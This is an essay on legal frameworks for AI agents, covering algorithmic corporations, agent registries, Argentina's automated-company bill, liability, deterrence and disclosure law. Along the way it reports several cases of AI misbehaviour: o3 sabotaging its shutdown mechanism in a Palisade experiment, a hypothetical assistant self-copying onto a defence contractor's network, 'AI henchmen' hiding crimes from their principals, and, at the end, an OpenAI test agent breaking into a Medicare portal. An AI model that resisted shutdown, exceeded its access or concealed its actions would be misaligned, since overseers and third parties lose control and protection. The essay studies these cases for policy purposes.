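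In one hypothetical case, a household in 2030 asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that network.

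A court would need to know which human was behind the agents. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity, and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers' identities. Deterring the agents themselves would also require knowing which ones act together toward the same goals, which they call thick identity. Punishing one agent will not deter another that has different goals and loses nothing from the punishment.

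Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that human beings own and AI agents run. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post by the same three authors, adds some details. Suppose a florist wants AI agents to run her online shop:

1. She registers an A-corp. The public register gives it a unique number and names her as the owner. If she sells it, the sale takes effect only when the register records it, as with land.
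2. The government issues the A-corp a digital key, and the florist gives the key to an AI manager. A contract or payment counts as the A-corp's only if it carries valid digital credentials.
3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions, called tokens. One agent may look up suppliers' prices, and another may spend up to $100 on stock.
4. Banks and suppliers check the token before they act. If the agent that looks up prices tries to buy roses, the bank refuses the payment.
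5. If something goes wrong, an investigator traces the action from the token back to the key, the A-corp and the florist.
6. A court can make the A-corp pay from its own assets, which may include computing power as well as money. The florist normally loses no more than her stake.

The tracing in steps 2 to 5 is the most convincing part of the proposal, because banks and software companies already use similar technology. It also helps with a problem in Hobbes's account, which left outsiders to find out for themselves what a representative had authority to do. The A-corp cannot escape a claim by saying that an agent exceeded its authority, because any action under the A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's own.

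The argument about thick identity is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues reason that an AI agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, so an AI manager will avoid fines that would drain the A-corp's resources and will give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals. They expect A-corps that manage this badly to run out of money and disappear.

This prediction comes from economic theory and assumes that the agents care about losses and keep their resources inside the A-corp. Bankruptcy also removes a badly run A-corp only after it has done damage. If registration is cheap, the owner can then start another, as owners of failed companies sometimes do now.

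### Stopping an agent as well as its company

A company exists only as long as the law recognizes it. Watson quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari on the carmaker Peugeot, which could lose all its employees and factories and still exist as a legal person. But if a court dissolved Peugeot, the company would no longer exist, even if its factories were still standing.

An AI agent doesn't depend on the law in this way. Cancelling an A-corp's key would stop the agents from signing contracts or using its bank account, but the software could keep running on any computer it could reach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Seizing the A-corp's own computers would not stop those copies.

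An agent may also resist being shut down. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. The test was artificial and o3 is now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents would resist. But they do show that a regulator shouldn't rely on an agent to switch itself off.

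Withdrawing an AI agent's freedom requires someone to cancel its legal powers and someone to stop the software. A licence should name the people who can do each, and they should practise before an emergency.

### Identifiers for agents

A government could also register AI agents without giving them companies to run. Technical standards already do part of this. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, the Agent2Agent Protocol lets them communicate with each other, and login systems control what they may use. Blycha and colleagues argue that these systems can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether whoever gave the permission had the right to give it.

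A hotel key card has the same limitation. It opens the lock but doesn't prove that the person holding it has paid for the room.

Blycha and colleagues propose an independent register that links every AI agent to at least one identified legal person. Each entry would carry rules in a form that software can check while the agent acts. These rules could draw on contracts, legislation and court decisions. The system would also include a way to revoke the agent's authority. The agent would be a registered object that somebody else is responsible for, so the proposal avoids much of the argument over whether AI should have legal personhood. But the responsible legal person could be a company, and an investigator might then have to look further to find a human.

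An obvious weakness is that some owners may not register their agents. Blycha and colleagues believe that people in most organisations already use AI agents without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They want organisations to admit only registered agents to their systems, which would give owners a reason to register them. An owner with criminal plans might still give a false name, so the register would also need to verify identities, which Britain's company register did not do for most of its history.

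### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina may be the first country to test some of these ideas in law. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace its 1972 companies law. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes Article 14, which defines an "automated company" as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operation. The company would be liable with its own assets for any harm its systems caused. It would also have to declare its status in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*.

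Besides letting AI do the daily work, the original text allowed AI agents to replace human beings on the board, according to an analysis by University of Buenos Aires researchers described in iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

Milei defended the bill in the *Financial Times*. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind it, told senators that an automated company would keep all the duties and restrictions of an ordinary joint-stock company, as Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* reports. Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the companies inspectorate, defended a related part of the bill on organisations that run on blockchain protocols. He argued that a protocol has no morals, so one programmed to obey the law will always obey it.

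That may be true of a short program with fixed rules, but it is not a safe assumption about AI agents. The Buenos Aires researchers warn that no one can guarantee that current AI systems will follow their rules in every situation, particularly in ones their developers did not foresee.

Harari attacked Milei's position within days. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary, he objected that corporate personhood would hand AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The A-corp proposal replies that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration, disclosed ownership and revocable keys would let the law control them. It criticises Article 14 for lacking these features and calls it "a label, not a leash". A rule that the company must pay is of little use to a victim who can't find out which company's agents caused the harm.

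Their reply addresses anonymity better than power. An A-corp with a named owner could still grow rich and try to influence politics, and LoPucki lists spending on political campaigns as a right that software could exercise through a company. Legislators who share Harari's concern could withhold that right, since Brensing's bundle of rights can be split up. In the United States, however, the *Citizens United* ruling might prevent this.

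The bill would also make state restrictions on companies exceptional and bar public registries from issuing rules that limit what the law permits, according to El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. Registrars from two provinces objected that the reform would intrude on provincial powers. But the head of the government's financial intelligence unit supported the reform, saying it would make companies easier to monitor and trace, La Nación's *Senado* reports.

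On 19 August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that the bill would make someone responsible for each automated company. Accounts differ on whether that must be a human being. Bullrich spoke of "physical" people, but also of a board with at least one legal person capable of controlling automated systems. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* reports that either a natural or a legal person could be responsible, while El Cronista's sources said that the new text would require identifiable human beings and that Sturzenegger agreed. This matters because a legal person can be another company, with its own owners to trace.

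In September, more than thirty civil society organisations asked Bullrich to delete Article 14. They wanted a separate law on AI-run companies, with compulsory audits and insurance, according to Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas*. In their letter, they noted that Emiliano Kargieman, who supports autonomous companies, had told senators that such companies need more regulation than traditional corporations. C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reported that the changes Bullrich had promised had still not appeared.

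iProfesional's later account has the bill still before the Senate, with its text open to change. Milei then called an extraordinary session of Congress for December with eleven topics, and the companies bill is not among those that El Litoral's *Diputados elige autoridades y activa en comisiones los temas de extraordinarias* names. The delay gives senators time to require a responsible human being behind every automated company, which would be harder to do once such companies had owners, customers and lawyers.

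## Setting duties and making someone answer for them

If Argentina's senators require a person behind every automated company, they will still have to decide what that person must do and what happens if they fail. Company law has long faced this problem with directors, who make too many different decisions for any legislature to write a rule for each one. The law therefore gives directors broad duties and leaves the rest to their judgement.

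### How directors' duties leave room for judgement

The bakery's directors owe it loyalty and care. Loyalty rules out self-dealing, as it does for lawyers and guardians, according to *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). Care requires directors to inform themselves and think before they decide.

Neither duty requires directors to be right. Suppose the bakery's board studies the market and borrows money for a new plant, and then demand for bread falls. Under the business judgment rule, American judges will not ask whether the plant was a good idea if the directors were honest, informed themselves properly and had no personal stake in the decision. This deference makes sense because judges usually know less about business than directors do and already know how the decision turned out, and because directors would stop building plants if they had to pay for every one that failed.

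Courts look at how a board decided. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without a valuation study. The next year Delaware let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many did. But a company can't exempt directors who are disloyal or act in bad faith.

People could judge an AI agent's decisions in the same way. The bakery could check which prices its flour-buying agent looked up before ordering, without expecting every order to be the cheapest possible. But courts defer to directors partly because they can look for reasons not to, such as a director's secret ownership of a flour mill. An AI agent's equivalent of a hidden interest might be a tendency it acquired in training, which no share register would show. It makes sense to defer to an agent's judgement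 only after someone has looked for such tendencies.

### The duty of oversight

Directors may also have to answer for wrongdoing they took no part in. In the 1990s Caremark, an American healthcare company, pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 a Delaware judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that would bring lawbreaking to its attention. Delaware's Supreme Court later classed a failure to try as disloyalty, so companies can't exempt directors from paying damages for it.

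In 2015, products from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety, although managers had been receiving reports of contamination for years. The company answered that it followed food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations in general. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed. It held that a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most important to its business, which for an ice cream maker include food safety. The court ruled before any trial, so it assumed the allegations were true. The parties later settled.

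These cases are still hard for shareholders to win, because a board that tries to monitor a risk and fails is usually not held liable. Having a committee that meets regularly may also protect a board, even if the committee achieves little.

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) applies the same duty to AI companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenage user, and awarded $6 million in total. The paper argues that after such a verdict, a technology company's board can no longer dismiss harm to users as an ordinary business risk and must monitor it. If that is right, the directors of a company that sells AI agents must at least have a way to find out when its agents break the law.

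All these duties bind the people who run a company. The company has its own obligation to obey the law, and the families of people who died from listeria could sue Blue Bell itself. The directors owed their duty of oversight to Blue Bell, so any damages they paid would go to the company. The duty protects outsiders only indirectly, because harming them can cost the company money.

### Who would owe what for an AI agent

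Suppose the bakery's flour-buying agent falsely tells a mill that a rival has offered a lower price. The mill believes the agent and cuts its own price. Who has done something wrong?

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, consider duties for people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. They give a sample rule for each:

| Who | Sample duty |
|---|---|
| Developer | Take reasonable care to ensure that the agent follows the law |
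| Possessor | Do not knowingly keep an agent that isn't law-following, with some exceptions |
| Deployer, who makes the agent available to others | Accept liability if the agent isn't law-following, however careful the deployer was |
| User | Do not knowingly use an agent that isn't law-following |

Only the developer can change how the agent is trained, while the deployer may choose the agent's tools and standing instructions. The bakery sets the goal, and it deserves more of the blame if it told the agent to get the lowest price by any means.

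The mill shouldn't have to work out which of them was at fault. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) proposes making companies strictly liable at first for harm from the AI they use, so the victim would not have to prove carelessness. Strine, who wrote the Blue Bell opinion as Delaware's chief justice, thinks a company's ignorance of how its AI works should count against it. Later, a company might be able to defend itself with reliable evidence that its AI was safer than human decision-making alone. Under such a rule, the mill could claim from the bakery, which could then try to recover the money from its suppliers.

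O'Keefe and colleagues would also place duties on the agent itself. They call it a "legal actor", an entity that has legal duties but need not have rights. These duties matter even though the agent can't pay damages, because in many cases an employer is liable for an employee's act only if the employee did something legally wrong. If software has no legal duties to breach, replacing an employee with software can remove the employer's liability as well.

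In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can't sue the state, which is immune, but can sue the warden, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI warden does the same thing, the prisoner gets no compensation. There is no person to sue, so the state has no damages to cover, and the medical staff are not to blame because the AI warden deceived them.

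Many legal duties also depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to an AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI system could often be judged by its acts, regardless of intent. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain someone else's property complies with a ban on doing so, whether or not it has a mind. Under this approach, all that would matter in the mill example is whether the rival's offer was false.

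### Loyalty and obedience to the law

The agent that deceived the mill was loyal to the bakery, so a duty of loyalty would not have prevented the lie. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to want what they call "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principals faithfully and break the law whenever that seems worth the risk. They compare such an agent to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it.

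They want AI agents in high-stakes roles to be law-following instead, and to refuse illegal orders even when obeying would help their principals. This matches the ordinary law of agency, in which an employee or other agent has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction. Refusal also protects against dictatorship, because a leader who wants to become a dictator needs the help of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. Loyal AI agents in those jobs would remove that protection.

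O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to a developer's own idea of good values because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle disputes about what those laws mean. They don't ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they regard criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law as the most important.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislators wrote existing laws for people and human organisations, so those laws may allow acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, many AI agents trading at once might learn to get around rules against market manipulation. Obeying the law is therefore a minimum standard for AI agents, and legislators will have to raise it when they find such gaps.

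### Duties to users and duties to owners

An AI agent that obeys the law can still serve its user badly. For example, a shopping agent might recommend the shop that pays its developer the highest commission, which may be legal. The obvious remedy is to give the developer a duty of loyalty to the user.

The law professor Jack Balkin proposed something similar for companies such as Facebook and Google, which he called information fiduciaries. They would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors do to patients. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) doubted that this would work. In *Symposium*, a blog post about the article, they explain that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, so it has little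 financial reason to put users first.

Tuch (2020) replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that this misunderstands Delaware law, which lets directors pursue profit only by legal means. If a statute gave the company a duty to its users, directors who intentionally broke that duty would be acting in bad faith towards the company, even if the breach made money. Tuch adds that financial firms already operate under fiduciary duties despite similar conflicts of interest.

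Tuch's legal argument is stronger, but Khan and Pozen's point about money still holds. A director who openly orders a breach is easy to condemn, but it is much harder to prove that a shopping agent's recommendations slightly favour shops that pay commission, and the company profits until someone notices. A rule against taking commission would be easier to check than a general duty of loyalty. The conflict of interest is also smaller when users pay for the agent themselves, as the bakery might.

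### When a penalty deters

Whether a duty changes behaviour depends partly on what a breach costs. Suppose a company gains G from a breach, the authorities catch it with probability p, and it then pays a penalty S. Assume that nobody can recover the gain itself, so the company keeps G even if the authorities catch it. The company gains G for certain and expects to pay p × S on average. The penalty deters only if the expected payment is greater than the gain:

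p × S > G, which is the same as p > G ÷ S

Say the bakery gains £100,000 a year from its agent's lies to mills, and the penalty is £1 million. The chance of detection needed to deter the bakery depends on how much of the penalty a court can actually collect:

| Amount the court can collect | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| £1,000,000 | Above 10% |
| £200,000 | Above 50% |
| £80,000 | None is high enough |

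In the last case the bakery would still make £20,000 even if the authorities caught it every time, so no amount of auditing would deter it.

If a court could take back the £100,000 gain and also collect £80,000, a chance of detection above about 56% would be enough. But the bakery would then need to have £180,000 that the court could collect. Strine argues that the money is often gone by then, because companies pay profits out to shareholders, who may earn back more than they invested while the company never fully compensates its victims.

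The formula leaves out other reasons to obey the law, such as conscience and fear of scandal. It also assumes that p is known, though unnoticed breaches are hard to count. Still, it shows why heavier fines often deter less than expected. Raising the official penalty from £1 million to £10 million makes no difference to a company if a court can collect only £80,000 from it.

### Owners who cannot pay

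Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they have too little money to pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful, because they ignore whatever part exceeds their assets. If an AI agent could cause £10 million of damage and its owner has £80,000, the threat of liability gives the owner no reason to spend more than £80,000 on preventing it.

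Owners can also make themselves judgment-proof. A large company, for example, could run a risky agent through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. A court could seize an A-corp's assets, but only those it still owned when the court ruled.

One remedy is minimum capital, which requires the company to keep some money available. The deterrence condition gives a rough figure. If a breach would gain £100,000 and the chance of detection is 20%, the company needs more than £500,000 that a court can collect. Banks must continuously maintain capital in proportion to their risks, which is close to what an AI agent's owner would need. Ordinary company law is a poorer model, because a British public company must have at least £50,000 of share capital but may spend it, and a private company can start with £1. A capital requirement would be hardest on small businesses.

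With compulsory insurance, a small owner pays a premium instead of setting aside the full sum. Britain requires drivers to have insurance so that people they injure receive compensation even if the driver has no savings. Insurers also have a reason to inspect risky customers or charge them more. But an insured owner loses less from an accident, and may therefore take less care unless the insurer watches closely. Insurers normally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance suits accidents better than lies told for profit. They may also struggle to price cover for AI agents, which have a short claims history and whose copies could all fail on the same day.

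A third approach is to name a human who will answer for the agent. A person can lose a career or go to prison, and neither penalty depends on how much money the company has. Since 2016, British banks have had to name senior managers responsible for the main parts of their business. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

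But a named person may have a title and no real control over the agent. Brensing describes a proposal by the law professor Noam Kolt to keep a responsible human legally identifiable for every agent, and objects that this becomes a formality once no human is really making the decisions. An owner could pay somebody poor to take the blame. The law should accept only a person with the authority to stop the agent and enough information to know when to stop it.

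To deal with thinly funded subsidiaries, Strine would pass liability up the chain of ownership until it reaches a well-funded company with human investors and a human board. If that company couldn't pay in full, its individual investors would have to. This would make it pointless to hide an agent in an empty company, but it would also put the florist's savings at risk, whereas the A-corp proposal would normally limit her loss to her stake. Brensing proposes a milder version where each AI system runs an operating company owned by a holding company under human control.

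These remedies work best together. Insurance is most useful for compensating victims of accidents, while a named human with real authority is most useful against deliberate breaches by owners with little money. Capital helps with both but is expensive. None of them would be enough for an agent that could do more damage than any owner or insurer could pay for.

### Whether an AI agent responds to penalties

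So far the penalties have fallen on people and companies. It is less clear that a penalty would influence the agent.

An AI henchman would respond to penalties in a way, because it tries to keep its principal out of trouble. It would obey the law when the expected penalty (p × S) was greater than the gain (G) and break it otherwise. People, by contrast, obey laws largely because they accept them, according to work by the psychologist Tom Tyler that O'Keefe and colleagues cite. A society can therefore manage with low rates of detection for many offences, but it couldn't if henchmen did much of the work. Henchmen might also lower the chance of detection by hiding their crimes from their own principals. The principals could then honestly deny knowing about the crimes, which would weaken the case against a named human too.

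Other agents may not respond to penalties at all. A fine won't influence an agent that doesn't take money into account, and punishing one agent may not deter others. Developers can retrain an agent after a breach, but that is a repair rather than a punishment, like fixing the brakes on a car. The penalty has to fall on someone who can make the repair and would rather do so than pay.

Punishment afterwards sometimes can't reach anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on it when the stakes are high: lawbreaking by AI agents may be hard to detect, its effects may be hard to prove, companies may be unable to pay, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. In the deterrence condition, each of these lowers either p or the part of S that a court can collect.

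They therefore propose prior approval for some high-stakes uses. To get permission, a developer or deployer would have to show that an agent follows the law, and the agent would have to achieve a minimum score in an evaluation. They are most confident about this for government roles, such as the AI warden's. They also see a good case for it in private businesses, but worry that badly designed rules could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty.

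An owner's ability to pay for damage is another reason to demand less proof beforehand from the bakery's flour-buying agent than from one that controls a power grid. If the bakery's agent lies, a court could order the bakery to compensate the mills, using its plant and bank account if necessary. The grid agent could do far more damage than its owner could pay for, so the threat of liability can't replace proof beforehand.

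The evidence used to verify an agent should address the specific behavior people fear. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments verify that agents will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. An evaluator could order an agent to break the law for its owner's benefit, make detection look unlikely, and see whether the agent refuses.

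## Deciding what must be disclosed, to whom and how fast

An evaluation like this helps only the people who learn the result. The bakery can't judge its flour-buying agent by test results that the developer keeps to itself, and a regulator can't respond to a break-in that nobody reports. Whoever sets rules for AI agents must therefore decide what developers and owners have to reveal, to whom, and when.

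### How a listed company reports

The bakery publishes an annual report within four months of the end of its financial year. Accounting standards set how it measures profit and debt, so an investor can compare its figures with a rival bakery's. In other parts of the report, the directors describe the business and its risks in their own words.

It is harder to enforce the bakery's duty to announce sudden events, such as contamination that shuts its largest plant. Outsiders can see when an annual report is missing, but they may not know that there was any contamination to announce.

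The bakery must also tell the food safety authorities. Investors want to know what the closure will cost, while the authorities need batch numbers and delivery addresses before anyone else eats the bread.

Publishing everything immediately can do harm. A bank tells its supervisors about weaknesses that might start a run if depositors read about them. Someone who finds a security flaw in a website usually tells the owner first, because an early announcement would help thieves. But if a report stays secret forever, nobody outside can tell whether the authority acted on it. A sensible compromise is to report confidentially straight away and publish once the danger has passed.

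Regulators also have to choose how far to standardise what companies disclose. Fixed questions make companies easier to compare and blank answers easier to spot, but a company can answer every question and still leave out a problem the form's designers didn't foresee. AI agents keep failing in new ways, so a form covering them also needs an open-ended question.

### Whether compulsory disclosure helped investors

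After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress made companies disclose more. The Securities Act of 1933 covered sales of new shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required regular reports from companies listed on stock exchanges. Two economists checked the common assumption that these laws protected investors and were unconvinced.

George Stigler's *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) compared how new shares sold in the 1920s and around 1950 performed against the market over the five years after their sale. Both groups lagged behind the market, and Stigler concluded that later buyers did little better than earlier ones, and clearly no better if they sold within a year or two. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that Stigler's figures, once corrected, supported the law.

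In *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), George Benston compared New York Stock Exchange companies that already published their sales figures with those that began only when the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it. If investors had badly needed the figures, the two groups' shares should have behaved differently when the law took effect. Benston found no measurable difference.

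Neither study could settle the question. The Depression and a world war separated Stigler's two periods, so many other things had changed besides the law. Benston's companies were already publishing balance sheets and profits under the exchange's own rules, which left little for the law to add. The 1934 Act also punished false statements by companies in both of his groups, and comparing the groups can't reveal a benefit they shared.

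A better test came in 1964, when Congress extended the disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, studied what happened to their share prices. According to an early draft of the paper, these companies had to start giving shareholders regular audited accounts, information before shareholder meetings, and details of insiders' holdings and trades. The rules for companies on the two main New York exchanges did not change, so those companies could serve as a comparison.

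The study measures abnormal returns, which are gains beyond those expected from similar shares. If an affected company's shares rose by 25% while comparable unaffected shares rose by 10%, the abnormal return would be about 15%. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the most affected companies had abnormal returns of 11.5% to 22.1% from when legislators proposed the law until it took effect. They also found a gain of about 3.5% in the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply. In a shorter version for *Regulation* magazine, they concluded that the benefits, measured by share returns, substantially exceeded the cost of complying.

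This is fairly strong evidence that investors valued the information. It is weaker evidence that society gained, because Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of investors' gain came from insiders. If a director stops overpaying himself because shareholders can now see his pay, the shareholders gain what he loses. The study also cannot separate the effect of the accounts from that of the audit or the insider reports, since all three began at the same time.

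Share prices also don't reflect harm to the people living beside the polluted river. Greenstone and colleagues think that disclosure made managers focus more narrowly on shareholder value, which may not help those neighbours. People an AI agent might harm usually have no shares to sell either, so disclosures about harm need to reach someone who can stop the agent.

### When governments report on themselves

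Governments publish figures on their own performance and often have reasons to make them look good. Economists can check some of these figures against satellite records of how brightly each country shines at night, because the light tends to increase as the economy grows.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared changes in night-time light with the growth governments reported. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, even after he allowed for many other differences between the countries. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 2% would typically report about 2.7%. The exaggeration was greater where governments had more to gain from it or faced weaker constraints.

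Officials may have good reason to report the number expected of them. In an extreme case described in a Becker Friedman Institute research summary, the Soviet state executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked the results.

The 35% is an average, and it can't prove that any particular government lied. It also depends on light and output being related in the same way under both kinds of government, once Martinez has allowed for other differences. But the pattern of exaggeration supports his explanation. Martinez told UChicago Harris, his university's public policy school, that autocracies avoid inflating figures that third parties can check, such as international trade. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which nobody else can check.

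Democracies misreport too. In spring 2009 Greece told the European Union that it expected a budget deficit of 3.7% of GDP that year. In October a newly elected government raised the estimate to 12.5%, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, later put the deficit at more than 15%. Eurostat had questioned Greek figures for years, but in 2005 member states had refused to let it audit national accounts. Member states gave Eurostat stronger powers in 2010, after the debt crisis had begun.

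Both cases suggest pairing a self-report with a measurement that the reporter doesn't control. For the bakery's agent, this could be the mills' records of what the agent told them, and for an agent that browses the web, it could be logs kept by the sites it visits. An auditor can also confirm what a company discloses, and such records would make that easier.

### What AI developers publish

AI developers have published a great deal voluntarily, and two groups of researchers have tried to measure how much. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report these averages:

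| Year | Companies | Average score | How researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Collected what was already public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Asked companies for reports, which could include new information |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Asked for reports, and collected the information themselves for six companies |

Transparency scores fell sharply in 2025, but the researchers had also rewritten many of the questions, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms that several became harder to satisfy. Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and the totals don't show how much of this was due to the new questions. Some companies did become more secretive, however, which stricter scoring can't explain. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

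The rise in 2024 is more encouraging. Each company released new information on 16.6 questions on average, apparently because researchers asked for it and were going to publish the scores. But this pressure has limits. In 2025 IBM scored 95, which shows that a commercial developer can answer nearly every question, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Five of the most important developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

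The record on the safety of AI agents is worse. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public answers to 45 questions about each of 30 widely used agents. Eight of the questions concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public answer to these in 135 of 240 cases.

Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 of the agents. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself and not just the model inside it. This matters because an agent's tools and memory can make it dangerous even if the model behaves well in conversation. Some developers disclosed little more than that a check had happened. HubSpot, for example, named the firm that had tried to break into its agent platform but gave no methods or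 results.

A missing answer doesn't prove that nobody ran the test. Not every developer with decent results publishes them, though in theory they all would, because customers should treat silence as a bad sign. Perhaps customers don't look, or they have no better alternative. The researchers found poor disclosure about safety in both editions, but they changed their selection criteria after the first, in 2024, so comparing the two doesn't give a precise trend.

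For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues also found no policy of telling people and websites by default that the agent is an AI. Six agents identify themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, attaches a digital signature to each request, which a website can check before letting the agent in. A yearly safety report could not replace the signature, because the website needs the information when the agent arrives.

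### Disclosure laws in New York and California

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the software. The summary reports impact ratios, which are calculated by a standard method. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum acceptable ratio.

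For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found bias audits from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The law applies only when software plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether it does. An employer with no audit on its website might have used no software, decided that the law didn't apply, or ignored the law, and a candidate couldn't tell which.

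The city mostly waited for candidates to complain, but candidates can't complain about software they don't know about. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. It would have helped to require every large employer to file a statement each year, even if only to say that it uses no such software, because anyone could then see that a missing statement was a breach.

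California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models, with its heaviest duties on the largest companies. It combines several kinds of disclosure:

| What the developer discloses | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| How it manages catastrophic risks | The public | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days |
| A report on each new model | The public | Before or at release |
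| A summary of risks from using its models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months |
| A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

The incident reports are confidential, but from 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary every year. A developer that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

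SB 53 sets clear deadlines, but only for a narrow group of events. An event usually counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into a computer system and reads some files would usually fall outside the definition.

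### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally and set it to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026). When the agent couldn't get the data, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, where it ran commands, read internal files and wrote a file. An index like Staufer and colleagues' would not have covered this agent because it was not a public product.

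The consequences seem to have been minor. The portal held statistics and no patient records. But the government learned of the breach very late, as emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
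| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security hole | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

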